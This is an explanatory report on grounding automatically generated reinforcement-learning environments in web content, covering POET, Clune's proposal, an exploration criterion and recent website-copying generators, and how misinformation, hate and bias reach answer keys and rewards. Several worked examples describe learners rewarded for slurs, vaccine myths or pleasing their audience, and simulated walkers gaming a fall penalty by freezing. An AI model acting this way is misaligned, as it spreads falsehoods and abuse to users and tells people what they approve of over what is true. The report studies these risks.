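# Using the open internet as ground truth for automatically generated learning environments: bias, misinformation and harmful content

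## Learning environments, environment generators and the internet as ground truth

A learning environment is a simulated or real setting in which an AI system acts, observes the results and receives a numerical reward. Developers train systems in these environments by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system so that actions followed by high reward become more frequent. An environment generator is a program, now often a language model, that builds environments and their tasks automatically. An unconstrained generator may fill a training run with tasks unrelated to the real world, and one proposed remedy is to let it draw on the internet. The internet contains enormous quantities of photographs, lectures, exercises and records of human conversation, along with rumours, abuse, partisan baiting and the prejudices of everyday language. A system trained on tasks made from this material may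 learn those rumours, attacks and prejudices as fact.

### States, actions and reward

At each moment an environment is in some state. The learner, which researchers call the agent, receives an observation of that state and picks an action according to its policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that turns observations into actions. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, write the aim of training as making

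J = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

as large as possible. Here rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that can make distant rewards count for less, and E is the average over everything that may happen when the agent follows its policy. The designer's wishes enter this formula only through the reward.

For example, *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) trained simulated two-legged walkers to cross obstacle courses. At each step, the walker receives 24 numbers: ten readings from simulated laser rangefinders and fourteen values that describe its tilt, its speed, whether its feet touch the ground and the like. It responds with four numbers that drive its hips and knees. It loses 100 points if it falls. Otherwise it earns 130 times the distance it has just moved forward, minus small penalties for tilting and motor effort. A course counts as solved when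 the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

When the team trained fresh walkers directly on three difficult courses, the best of five attempts on each scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to move forward a little and then freeze in front of a serious obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. The reward unintentionally favoured this over clumsy attempts to jump. An environment with a faulty answer key would likewise reward its learner for behaviour that nobody wanted.

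### Why researchers want environments made automatically

POET, the algorithm the paper is named after, overcame the problem of frozen walkers by generating courses as well as training walkers on them. It begins with flat ground and one untrained walker. A few quantities define each course: stump height, gap width, the height and number of stairs, and surface roughness. Once a walker scores 200 on its course, the algorithm may copy that course and change some of the quantities at random. It keeps the new course only if the walker from the original course scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that are currently too hard or too easy. Of the courses that pass, it favours those least like the ones it already has. Each walker keeps training on its own course, and the algorithm periodically checks whether a walker from another course would do better there.

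Without these exchanges, the algorithm never solved a course in the most difficult class. In one exchange, a walker that had settled into a crouching shuffle on flat ground was copied to a course with small stumps, where the copy had to learn to stand up and jump. When the upright gait was brought back to the flat course, it eventually earned 349 points, against 309 for the old gait after the same amount of computation. These results support automatic generation as a way to train in one small domain. POET used no web material and took every score from simulated physics, so its success is not evidence about whether a web-based generator would be safe.

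Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, argues for generating environments automatically because people do not know which environments a generally capable learner would need, or in what order, and because building them by hand is slow, expensive and limited by how well people understand the learner. Self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, automatically supplies increasingly strong opponents. But Clune points out that no amount of virtual football will teach a system to drive or write poetry, because only the opponents change.

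Recent prices give the argument some commercial support. Barber and Denain, writing in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, gathered answers from 18 people at AI companies and the firms that build environments for them. Most put the cost of one task at between $200 and $2,000. A simple replica of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging service. Several said the hard part was producing more tasks without lowering their quality.

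### Clune's proposal

Jeff Clune, one of two senior authors on the POET paper, had a larger aim than generating obstacle courses. His essay proposes an AI-generating algorithm, which, given enough computing power, would itself produce general AI (roughly, AI at least as smart as people), much as evolution produced the human mind. The algorithm would search for network designs and learning rules, and would also generate the environments to learn in. Clune judged generating environments to be the least studied of these parts and probably the hardest. He suggested that a generator could either make environments that teach a skill chosen in advance or keep inventing challenges indefinitely, in the expectation that general intelligence will eventually emerge as the solution to some of them.

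POET could only combine obstacles such as stumps and gaps, so it could never produce a door, a lake or a game of chess. Clune therefore turned to neural networks that could in principle produce any environment. One of his own experiments shows the difficulty with this freedom. His group trained a network to produce practice images for a second network, which had to learn to read handwritten digits. A person would not have recognised the images as digits, but the second network learned from them four times faster than from real ones.

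A test on real digits kept that experiment tied to something people care about. An open-ended generator has no such test, and Clune listed grounding, or making what the generator produces "relevant to us and our universe", as a major open question. The prospect of failure did not greatly alarm him, because a truly general intelligence, however alien, could presumably learn to communicate with people, and he thought it would be fascinating to study.

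Later in the essay, Clune suggests speeding up the generation of environments by giving the generator access to the internet. It could then learn to make tasks from what it finds, such as classifying real images, imitating the skills of people and animals in online videos, or solving textbook problems and existing AI benchmarks. He expects this to speed up progress whether or not the generator has a fixed target. He also thinks the resulting AI might be better at solving problems in our world, and that it and people might understand each other better. The hope for better mutual understanding in effect answers his earlier question about grounding, though he does not connect the two passages. In the single paragraph he gives the proposal, Clune points to earlier successes in learning by imitation but reports no experiment with a web-connected generator, and he does not say who would choose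 the material or what would count as a right answer.

Jiang and colleagues came to a similar view three years later. They rejected the game Minecraft as a training world for general intelligence, arguing that nobody should trust an expert Minecraft player to drive a car, and named the internet as a viable candidate. Their grounding term, which penalizes straying too far from chosen example tasks, expresses Clune's question mathematically. They also describe the internet as "capturing the world's knowledge", which is an overstatement because much of what people post is not knowledge.

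The safety section of Clune's essay does not discuss harmful web content. His concern about values is that researchers who imitate the ruthlessness of natural selection may breed an AI given to violence, hatred and deception, because those traits win in the simulated world. The hatred in this scenario comes from competition and would arise without any web content. The following year, in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked whether anyone can steer a creative process whose designer influences its products only indirectly. They do not discuss web content either.

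### Four routes from the web into an environment

"Access to the internet" can mean different things, and how much a developer can do about bad material depends on how that material enters the environment.

The simplest way to use the web is to pick items from it as seed examples and have the generator turn them into tasks. Textbook exercises are an obvious choice, and Barber and Denain mention a bounty scheme from the company Prime Intellect that includes tasks built on textbook questions. Whoever picks the seeds can read them first. If someone records which seed each task came from, the developer can trace a bad task to its source.

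Web text can also affect an environment without anyone opening a web page. A language model first learns to predict a web corpus, a huge collection of pages gathered for training. If that model then writes the environments, as in the systems that *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) describes, its learned associations shape the characters, situations and answer keys it invents. A reviewer can inspect the finished environment but has no list of source pages to check.

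A learner may act directly on a website or a copy of one. In an example from Barber and Denain, the learner must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates on a copy of Airbnb. The builder of a copy decides what its pages contain. On a live site, the learner sees whatever the public has put there that day, including reviews, comments and advertisements, and anything it posts reaches real people.

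Users are the remaining source. Jiang and colleagues imagine a virtual assistant whose developers, after release, collect the conversations in which it did badly and train it on them. The developers judge success by signs such as whether users engaged with what the assistant offered. Microsoft advertised a cruder version of this idea for its Twitter chatbot Tay. According to the profile quoted in *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (Scherer, 2016), Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. Unlike textbooks, users can respond to the system, so someone who wants it to repeat an insult can keep trying until it does.

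One environment may combine several of these. For example, a language model could write a copy of a discussion forum, seed it with real threads and later add conversations with users. It would then be hard to trace a particular falsehood to its source.

### Four kinds of harmful material

*Misinformation* means false or misleading claims, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Suppose a generator builds a medical quiz from a website that recommends antibiotics for the common cold. The answer key repeats this advice, so a learner that correctly says antibiotics do not work against viruses is marked wrong.

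*Hateful content* attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group. It could enter a learning environment through a simulated forum modelled on real threads, where the learner's task is to write replies that the other members approve of. If the simulated members approve of slurs against immigrants, as some members of the real forum did, the learner is rewarded for writing slurs.

*Polarising content* increases hostility between social or political groups, and it may be entirely true. For example, a learner might run a simulated news page and earn a reward for every click. If the simulated readers, modelled on records of real ones, click most on accurate reports of crimes by supporters of the party they dislike, the learner will soon show them little else, and fact-checking won't catch the problem.

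*Natural-language bias* consists of associations between groups and traits that a system learns from ordinary text. A language model that writes ten thousand office simulations might make nearly all the engineers men and nearly all the secretaries women. This pattern appears only across the whole set, because no single office is objectionable. A learner trained on the set can earn rewards by guessing a colleague's job from their first name, since the guess will usually be right.

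Bias, misinformation and harmful content overlap: a false rumour about a minority, for example, is also an attack on it. Harmful material in a task does harm when the reward favours it, not merely by being present. A task may include a false claim so that the learner can practise refuting it, or an abusive post so that the learner can practise moderation.

### Three meanings of "ground truth"

In machine learning, ground truth is the reference used to judge whether a learner's outputs are right or wrong. Often it is just the data at hand, although the phrase suggests established fact. Jiang and colleagues describe learning from examples by treating each pair of input and correct output as a sample from a "ground-truth distribution", and a model does well when its outputs match that distribution. If the inputs are the beginnings of web pages and the outputs are the words that follow, a model's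 output counts as correct when it finishes a conspiracy theorist's sentence the way the theorist did.

Suppose a parent asks whether the measles vaccine causes autism. If ground truth means what people write, the answer is yes on some forums and no on most medical sites. If it means what is true, the answer is no, however many pages claim otherwise. If it means how a system ought to behave, an assistant needs the facts but must also decide how to speak to a frightened person and when to send them to a doctor.

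Misinformation causes harm when a generator treats what people write as true. Bias is harder to deal with because it can come from accurate text. In many countries most nurses are women, so a text that reflects this matches both common usage and the facts. A system that marks down male applicants for nursing jobs on that basis is still unfair, and fact-checking the text would not have prevented it.

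Clune's suggested tasks rely on different kinds of ground truth. A computer can often check the answer to a mathematics textbook problem independently, much as simulated gravity determined whether a walker in POET had fallen, so an error in the textbook need not affect the reward. Image classification usually relies on labels that people chose. Learning from videos uses what people did as the model to copy, whether they did it well or badly. For tasks about how a system should behave, the web contains records of how people behave and arguments about how they should, and somebody still has to decide which of these to reward.

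## What theory predicts when a generator is grounded in the web

A web-connected generator could make far more tasks than anyone could train on, so there has to be a way to choose among them. Jiang and colleagues propose a rule, the exploration criterion (Equation 4 of their 2022 paper), that scores every candidate environment and selects the one with the highest score. They offer it as a way to frame the problem and say they have no specific method for carrying it out. The formula is not about harmful web content, so any consequence it has for hateful or false content is an inference.

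### The exploration criterion

The rule is

m* = arg max over m of [ C(m, π) + α_D Σᵢ Δ_D(m, mᵢ) − Σₖ αₖ Δ_G(m, mₖ) ]

Here m is a candidate environment, written as a computer program, π is the learner's current policy, and m* is the winning candidate.

C(m, π) is the *learning potential*, or how much the current learner could gain from training on m. Jiang and colleagues set three conditions for a high value. The learner must not yet fully succeed at the task, it must be able to improve efficiently, and the best behaviour in m must not conflict with the best behaviour in other environments. A task's learning potential falls as the learner masters it.

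The middle term is a *diversity bonus*. It compares m with each environment mᵢ on a short list of the best found so far, and adds points for being different from them. Without it, the search might settle on variations of one kind of task.

The last term is the *grounding penalty* for distance from the seeds mₖ, which are example tasks chosen by the designers. Jiang and colleagues include it because a generator without it would write mostly programs that do not run, and most of those that did run would be nonsense. The weights α_D and αₖ are positive and set how much each comparison counts. People can change the seeds and their weights during training.

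The grounding penalty depends on how a designer measures the distance between programs. Two suggested measures are the number of edits needed to turn one program into the other and the difference between a pretrained model's internal representations of them. In the medical quiz about antibiotics and colds, the versions with the right and wrong answer keys may differ by a single word, so edit distance would give them almost the same penalty. A designer could add a better test, and Jiang and colleagues mention checking whether simulated objects obey the laws of physics, but most claims about medicine or immigration can't be checked mechanically in this way.

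The consistency condition favours agreement among quizzes, whether or not they are correct. It can be a safeguard when one quiz recommends antibiotics and ten advise against them, but if nine in ten seeds repeated the myth, the correct quiz would be the one that conflicts with the others.

Jiang and colleagues recommend the internet because they want a domain that keeps growing with the learner and has the quality of real tasks. The internet does grow, but whether it has the right quality depends on which part of it a generator uses. They leave open which part should come first. Their example is a choice between starting with videos and starting with conversation or information retrieval, which does not involve the reliability of the material.

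### A worked example

Suppose the generator must choose between two simulated forums that reward the learner for replies the members approve of. Task A copies a hateful forum and Task B copies a balanced one. The developer collected the seeds automatically, and many of them come from threads like those in A. In the invented numbers below, diversity has a weight of 0.5 and distance from the seeds has a weight of 1. Each comparison is already summed over the relevant environments.

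| | Learning potential | Diversity | Distance from seeds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A (hateful forum) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 + 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.75 |
| Task B (balanced forum) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 + 0.15 − 0.4 = 0.25 |

The formula favors task A by 0.5 and has no term for truth or harm. A's hatefulness may even add to its advantage. A learner with some training in politeness does badly at first on a forum where users applaud slurs, so it has plenty of room to improve, and it can do so because slurs are not hard to learn.

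B outscores A only if the designer subtracts more than 0.5 from A's score for some other reason. Suppose a classifier rates each task's harmfulness from 0 to 1, with A at 0.8 and B at 0, and the penalty is this rating multiplied by a weight. The weight must then exceed 0.625. If the classifier rates A only 0.2 because the forum's members use coded insults, the weight must exceed 2.5. At that weight, a harmless task mistakenly rated 0.2 also loses 0.5 points, and the generator may discard it.

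### The argument and its starting point

The general argument is that a generator grounded in the web scores tasks higher when they resemble the web, and the learner earns reward for fitting those tasks. Where the web differs from the world, the learner would therefore acquire false answers or hostile habits.

The web differs from the world. For example, people who recover from a cold without antibiotics seldom post about it. Jiang and colleagues add that any fixed collection of data is incomplete and goes out of date. But the difference is much larger for some topics than for others. Multiplication tables on the web are mostly right, so a generator that used only those would pass on few errors.

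A copy of a hateful forum may accurately show how its members talk, so in that respect the web matches the world. But the members' behaviour on the forum differs from the behaviour the designer wants, and a more accurate copy would not reduce that difference.

### Choosing the seeds

However, the criterion pulls tasks towards the seeds that somebody has chosen, not towards the web as a whole, so strong grounding magnifies whatever those seeds contain. In the invented example, if the developer takes the seeds from balanced forums, so that A is at distance 0.4 and B at 0.1, B wins by 0.55 to 0.45. Doubling the weight on distance then extends B's lead from 0.1 to 0.4. With the original seeds, the same doubling extends A's lead from 0.5 to 0.8.

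Jiang and colleagues list the proper strength of grounding as an open question, but for another reason. They worry that a strong penalty will make the search skip unfamiliar tasks that would teach the learner more. Researchers in evolutionary computing have often found that a search for novelty reaches a good solution where a direct search for the goal does not, because it finds useful stepping stones. A developer who takes this seriously will loosen the grounding or add more varied seeds, though adding thousands of seeds usually means adding pages that nobody has read.

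Documents can be selected carefully on a modest scale. In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write questions from documents and then answer them without seeing the documents. They used 20,000 documents from collections made for mathematics and general reasoning. In a test on one small model, the average benchmark score was 43.9% when training used the documents and 40.7% when it did not, so grounding in selected text helped.

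Other projects draw on a wider range of websites. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a system for training agents to use computers, which takes its seed websites from a large index of public addresses. A language model summarises each site and invents tasks for it, and a two-stage filter then screens the tasks. The live-web tasks are limited to those an agent can complete safely and without logging in, which restricts what the agent does but does not test whether the site is truthful. Deliberately ambiguous tasks are kept if a language model judges them realistic, and tasks based on a hateful forum would easily meet that standard.

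So the reply is a good one when people can read the seeds, but it weakens as the number of seeds grows. It is also weaker against bias, because bias may not be visible in any single seed.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Where a computer can check an answer independently, as with many textbook sums, the argument fails, because the reward no longer follows the source.

But the word "verifiable" now covers tasks with no such check. To address a shortage of problems whose solutions a computer can confirm, *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) makes new ones from text that a computer cannot confirm. A language model removes a few important sentences from a passage and writes plausible but wrong alternatives. The learner must pick the original sentences, which serve as the "ground-truth answer", and verification only checks that it did. If the removed text recommended antibiotics for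 a cold, that recommendation would be the correct answer.

Liu and colleagues also take their answers from documents. They write that this ensures factual accuracy, but it only ensures that the answers agree with the documents, including any errors in them. Still, using documents keeps out some of the model's inventions. Liu and colleagues report that in R-Zero, a system that invents its questions without documents, the accuracy of the model's own answer labels fell from 79% to 63% as training went on.

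Those errors are probably a minority in technical subjects. Lu and colleagues made about 180,000 cybersecurity tasks, mostly from web pages, and 100 training steps on them raised a small model's average score on three benchmarks by 4.44 percentage points. That gain would be surprising if most of the answer keys were wrong. They also told the model that wrote the tasks to extract an educationally valuable passage from each page and to return nothing if it found none.

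Selecting for difficulty can nonetheless concentrate the errors that remain. Lu and colleagues discard web-based questions that the learner answers correctly in all 16 attempts. For example, 20 of 1,000 questions might have a wrong answer key (these numbers are again invented). The learner answers 600 of the 980 sound questions correctly every time, so these are discarded. It also answers the 20 faulty questions correctly, but its answers don't match the key, so those questions stay. The share of faulty questions rises from 2% to 5% (20 of the remaining 400).

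*SPICE* uses a different rule, which works partly in the learner's favour. If p is the share of the learner's attempts that match the key, the question writer's reward is

r = exp( −(V − 0.25)² / 0.02 ), where V = p(1 − p)

The reward reaches its maximum of 1 when the learner matches the key half the time. If the key repeats the myth about antibiotics and the learner rejects it every time, p is 0 and the reward is only about 0.04. If the learner answers with the myth once in eight attempts, the reward is about 0.37. A rule like this therefore steers the question writer away from myths the learner consistently rejects and towards those it accepts about half the time. This should work better against famous myths than obscure ones, which the learner is less likely to reject consistently.

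None of this helps with the simulated forum, where the members' approval is the reward and there is no answer to check.

### Modelling a falsehood without asserting it

A learner might predict what a hateful forum will applaud and still behave decently elsewhere, just as a historian can finish a propagandist's sentence without agreeing with it. Whether training has this result depends on what information the tasks include about where their answers come from.

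The mathematics comes from work on a related problem, in which a learner selects its own training data. Jiang and colleagues warn that this selection necessarily distorts the data and can produce biased models. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, work out when the distortion matters. ("Aleatoric" uncertainty is the kind that further experience does not remove.) Their example is a self-driving car on roads where ice is rare and hard to see. A training programme that seeks out difficult cases may show the car so much ice that it drives very slowly in fine weather.

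They show that the distortion changes the best policy only where the learner cannot infer the hidden factor from its observations so far. If the car could see the ice, it would slow down for ice and drive normally elsewhere, however often ice came up in training. The proof assumes that every condition in reality also occurs somewhere in training.

For a web-based quiz, the hidden factor is whose opinion the answer key follows. When a question names the source, as in "According to this forum, do antibiotics cure colds?", a learner can answer as the forum would without changing its answer to anyone else. "Do antibiotics cure colds?" doesn't name one. If the answer key follows the myth for a share s of such unmarked questions, answering yes scores s on average and answering no scores 1 − s. Once s passes one half, the best policy is to say yes every time, and a patient who asks the same question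 would get that answer whether or not the system believes it.

*Golden Goose* is safer than *SPICE* on this point because its learner sees the passage around the gap and can treat the task as completing a particular author's text. *SPICE* hides the document from its learner to make the questions hard, which may also hide the only sign of who is making the claim.

The condition describes the best possible policy, which real training may not find. A network with limited training may apply behavior it learned on marked questions to unmarked ones. Only training experiments can show how often that happens.

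Jiang, Dennis and colleagues also propose a correction called SAMPLR. The simulator still shows the learner extra ice, but it calculates rewards and next states as if ice were as rare as it really is. The designer therefore has to know how common ice really is. A designer whose only reference is the web could correct the data only to the proportions found there, so the web's errors would remain.

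### Harm from clean seeds

Good seeds do not remove every danger once the learner gathers data from its own use. In the 2023 journal version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues added a warning that a system seeking new experiences might show a user inappropriate or misleading material because the user's reaction would be new to it. They also warned that malicious people might steer its learning towards spreading misinformation that benefits them. The first risk comes from the search for novelty, which the diversity bonus encourages, and would exist even if every seed were accurate.

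Retraining can also narrow the range of sources a system uses. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, a shopping assistant finds good deals on Amazon, so it visits Amazon more and collects more of its pages for training. It gets better at using Amazon and eventually looks nowhere else. They see the same loop behind the drift to extremes that some attribute to recommender systems. An assistant that first won approval in one political community could narrow to that community in the same way.

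### What the designer wants and what the algorithm pursues

Ecoffet and colleagues give a reason to doubt that adding a harm penalty to the criterion would be a sufficient remedy. They separate the *ideal objective*, which is what the designer wants (safety included), from the *explicit incentives*, which are what the algorithm actually optimises. A learner may also develop *agent incentives*, which can differ from both. For instance, evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and it gave people hunger, which kept their ancestors alive but now contributes to obesity.

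In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive is usually a fairly direct version of the goal, such as a classifier's accuracy, but in open-ended search it is a guess about which pressures will eventually produce something good. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to someone who regulates an economy. For the exploration criterion, the ideal objective might be a capable and harmless assistant, and the explicit incentives are the three terms of the formula. The learner's own incentive might turn out to be saying whatever its current audience approves of. A harm penalty brings the formula closer to what the designer wants, but the learner can still pick up the habit of pleasing its audience from civil forums.

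Ecoffet and colleagues also see an advantage in such gaps. They attribute much of what is valuable in human life to people using reason to question the drives that evolution gave them. A learner trained on prejudiced material might similarly reason its way out of the prejudice. They think this is more likely if there are objective moral truths for a capable mind to find. Philosophers dispute whether such truths exist, and it would be unwise to rely on a learner correcting itself this way.

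Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety work must come before the deployment of open-ended AI agents. They worry that designers may build their values into the process incorrectly, so that it systematically favours results they did not want. They also worry that inspections go out of date. By their definition, an open-ended system always goes on to make products that an observer with only today's knowledge would find harder to predict than its earlier ones. An inspector may judge that the expected harm of today's product is below an acceptable limit and then find that a later product exceeds it. For a web-based generator, this would mean that approving the first thousand tasks gives little assurance that the millionth is safe.

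The definition describes a failed inspection but does not prove that one will occur. A generator could produce new mazes forever, each harder to predict than the last, without harming anyone. Sheth and colleagues note that the corresponding misalignment with human values does not follow from their definition of open-endedness alone.

One of their suggested remedies applies directly to the criterion. It measures novelty in a way that also accounts for how close a task comes to breaking a safety constraint, and uses language models as judges where nobody can state the constraint formally. In the worked example, this could at most cancel the hateful task's diversity bonus of 0.25, so task A would still score 0.5 against 0.25 for B. The harm has to count against the total score or exclude the task outright. A judge trained on web text may also miss the coded insults that the classifier misses.

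Sheth and colleagues accept that open-ended methods can improve safety by producing hard test cases. The hateful forum could be such a test case if the task rewarded moderating it. That change would leave the task about as close to the seeds as before.

### The size of the effect

Theory identifies conditions under which a learner would pick up the web's faults, but it doesn't estimate how much the learner would pick up. That depends on how many seeds are faulty, how often the reward reflects the fault, what share of training the affected tasks make up and how far habits learned on them spread to other situations. The formula doesn't provide any of these quantities.

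Jiang, Dennis and colleagues measured losses from distorted data in two small simulated worlds. In one, the learner passes through up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana, without knowing which is correct. The apple is correct 70% of the time and scores 3 points when correct, while the banana scores 10, so always choosing the banana scores 3.0 on average against 2.1 for the apple. An uncorrected training programme kept switching the correct fruit in ways that led the learner to make mistakes, and its learners did worst of all the methods compared.

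In the other, a simulated racing car crosses patches of invisible ice, which cover about 6% of the track on average. Under these realistic conditions, cars trained with the uncorrected programme scored 543, against 616 with SAMPLR, a loss of about 12%. When ice covered 40% of the track, they scored 43 against 195. The bias also ran in the opposite direction from the paper's opening example. The uncorrected programme used tracks with less ice than random selection would have, probably because clear tracks allow higher scores and so larger shortfalls. If the direction of the bias is hard to predict in a racing simulation, it will be even harder to predict across the whole web.

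Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a kind of experiment that could supply the missing numbers. They would run an open-ended search for a fixed time, split it into identical copies, continue each with different random numbers, and see how far the copies diverge. A developer could split a web-based generator the same way, give half the copies screened seeds and the other half unscreened ones, and compare the resulting learners.

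## How current environment generators use web material

None of the teams described below compared learners from screened and unscreened seeds, but their designs show how much web material reaches a learner and by what path. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and divides generated environments into two families. In symbolic synthesis, explicit rules, usually code, determine what happens after each action, while in neural synthesis a neural network predicts it. Li and colleagues describe a shift within the symbolic family from environments built around existing tasks to ones modelled on real services, and then to ones that a model writes from scratch.

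They also list four qualities that builders try to measure: correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity. They consider correctness the only one that existing tests cover well. None of the four measures whether the content is true or decent. Fidelity means resemblance to the real thing, so an exact copy of a hateful forum would score highly.

### Rebuilding a website from screenshots

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) presents VeriEnv, which makes a working copy of a real website on the researchers' own computers. The process starts with screenshots of the landing page and some other pages. GPT-5.2, acting as a coding agent (a model that writes and runs programs), describes the site in writing from these screenshots, then builds its pages, server and database. Screenshots show only a small part of a site's content, so the researchers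 instruct the agent to "populate realistic data instead of only a few dummy entries". The agent then clicks through its copy in an automated browser, reports bugs and repairs them. Each site takes 83.5 minutes and costs $3.60 on average.

Next, a language model writes about 50 tasks for each copy. Every task comes with a short program that produces the answer key by searching the copy's database. For example, one task is to find the name and minimum rent of the cheapest apartment listing in Columbus, Ohio. Chae and colleagues report 149 copied sites and 7,400 tasks. They had models attempt tasks on 97 of the sites, then fine-tuned the models on only the attempts that matched the answer key.

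The method improved small models on sites they had not trained on. Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, went from 7.9% to 13.9% on tasks across five self-hosted websites, and from 13.2% to 20.5% on 220 tasks on live websites.

Ground truth in VeriEnv is the content of a copied website, which may differ from the original site or the world. Some of the answer keys that Chae and colleagues print are odd. On the copy of Epicurious, a recipe site, the key gives Korean as the cuisine of a gluten-free cinnamon crumb cake. On the copy of the music database Discogs, a trending release has the title "Open-architected maximized Local Area Network". These examples are unlikely to harm anyone, but the copy of Drugs.com covers medical information. There, the learner must look up the interaction between hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid, and the key requires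 the word "minor". The learner earns its reward because that word is in the copy's database, whether or not a pharmacist would agree.

Four graduate students inspected 30 examples and found that about 90% of functions such as search and login worked, 90% of the tasks were possible, and 76% of the automatic checks correctly judged whether a task was complete. Most of the faulty checks were wrong because a reset had refilled the database with different random data, which no longer matched the answer key. The students also rated the sites' appearance, but their questionnaire had no questions about whether any content was false, abusive or prejudiced.

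Chae and colleagues warn that the copies "may inadvertently encode biased or unsafe content present in source sites". In VeriEnv, the screenshots limit how much source content reaches the copies. A screenshot of a news site's front page contains some headlines but not the archive behind them, so the coding agent has to invent the rest.

### Recording real pages

Other systems use much more of the original text. *WebArena* (2023), the source of the five self-hosted sites in VeriEnv's test, filled its sites with data imported from real counterparts. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), from Apple, automated a more literal method. An agent visits a real site while software records all traffic between the browser and the site. The software then identifies and ignores details that change between visits, such as timestamps, so that the saved responses can answer a later learner's requests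 offline. The team kept about 15,600 recorded environments in which an agent could still complete its task.

The environment therefore contains, word for word, whatever was on the pages when they were recorded. Another model, GPT-4o, provides the reward by judging from the task, the agent's actions and the screenshots whether the agent succeeded. Its verdicts matched human ones 88% of the time. *MintAct* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used Weblica's environments to train a later family of agents that operate phones, desktops and websites, so a bad page in the recordings could affect both projects.

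*WebAnything* (Xie, Cai et al., 2026) reconstructs 244 websites, including BBC News, Reddit, X and the medical site WebMD. One agent explores each site, records its pages, images and responses to clicks, and programs a working copy. A separate verifier compares the copy with these records and either returns a list of faults or sends the first agent back to the original site. The copies support 12,984 tasks that agents have completed. Training a nine-billion-parameter model on earlier examples from the copies raised its score from 16.4% to 29.7% on a revised version of WebArena's tasks.

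Xie and colleagues measured how much of a website's original wording remains in its copy. Their score is 1 when the copy and the source contain the same words equally often, and 0 when they share none. WebAnything averaged 0.85 on five sites, compared with 0.26 for WebHarbor, a collection of copies made with human help. The five sites were Apple, ESPN, the Cambridge Dictionary and two that list research papers, so the figure may not hold for Reddit or BBC News.

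By this standard, leaving out a false headline makes a copy worse, and the verifier should report the omission. Xie and colleagues discuss copyright, privacy, stolen credentials and abusive automation, and they exclude private user content from released environments, but they report no test for false or hateful public content.

### Environments written by a model

*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent World Model, a system that takes far less from the web. It starts with only the names of 100 popular websites. GPT-5 expands the list into 1,000 descriptions of services such as online shops and travel planners. A classifier rejects services that mainly present content, such as news sites, and keeps those whose users create, change and delete records.

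For each service, GPT-5 then writes ten tasks, a database to support them, sample records, the tools the agent will use, and code to check the result. If any code fails, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times. The average environment has 35 tools, 129 records and about 2,000 lines of code, and 100 environments cost about $57 to generate.

The team trained models on 526 of these environments. Their eight-billion-parameter model's score rose from 53.8 to 65.9 on a test of calling software functions correctly, and from 6.7% to 11.2% on tasks that use real online services. It improved even though GPT-5.1 found at least one bug in 74 of a sample of 100 environments.

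Apart from the 100 names, web material can enter only through what GPT-5 learned in training. The environments therefore contain no copied articles or comment threads, but they can still carry associations from ordinary language. The reviewing models checked whether tasks were feasible, whether the data fitted the tasks and whether the tools were complete. Wang and colleagues measured diversity by comparing service descriptions, database designs and tool lists. Neither the reviews nor the diversity measures would reveal a stereotype in the records, such as nearly every nurse being a woman.

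*AutoForge* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba, starts with written descriptions of software tools. A language model designs a database from these descriptions and programs the tools. The system links two tools when one's output could be the other's input, then follows random paths along the links to produce sequences of actions. It combines sequences and adds reasoning steps, such as totalling several prices. It then runs the whole sequence, saves the resulting database state, and writes a user request that should lead to that state. During training, another model plays the user.

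The trained model scored 76.3 on the telecoms part of a customer service test, compared with 26.3 for a Qwen3 model of the same size. Cai and colleagues' four research questions cover performance on familiar tasks, performance on unfamiliar tasks, the influence of simulated users and the contribution of each component, but not what the environments contain.

In neural synthesis, a model invents the response to every action instead of a program computing it. Reviewers can't search these responses for slurs or false claims before training begins, as they could with a database, because the simulator produces them only when the learner acts. Wang and colleagues built one such environment for comparison, using GPT-5 as the simulator. After training in it, their eight-billion-parameter model scored 52.5 on the function-calling test, slightly below its score before training.

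Li and colleagues also include models that predict images. If a developer trained one on internet video, the footage would determine how its simulated world behaves. Cars explode on impact far more often in action films than on roads, so a learner in a world modelled on such films might learn to avoid crashes because it expects explosions. Staged pranks or fabricated news footage might also shape the simulated world, with no written claim for a fact-checker to find.

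### A worked example: reposting a story

Suppose a generator has copied a discussion site and writes this task: "Find the most popular story about the measles vaccine and repost it to the Health board." The copy contains two stories about the vaccine. Story 57, with 900 votes, has the headline "Measles vaccine causes autism, doctor admits". Story 41, with 120 votes, reports a large study that found no link.

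AutoForge's rule for rewards makes the example easy to calculate. If S* is the reference state of the database and Ŝ is the state the agent leaves behind, then

R = 1 if Ŝ = S*, and R = 0 otherwise.

The reference solution sorts the stories by votes and reposts the first, so S* is the original database plus a repost of story 57. The last column of the table covers the hypothetical case in which story 57 had the same number of votes but was true.

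| What the agent does | Reward when story 57 is false | Reward when story 57 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts story 57 | 1 | 1 |
| Reposts story 57 with a note disputing it | 0 | 0 |
| Reposts story 41 instead | 0 | 0 |
| Declines and explains why | 0 | 0 |

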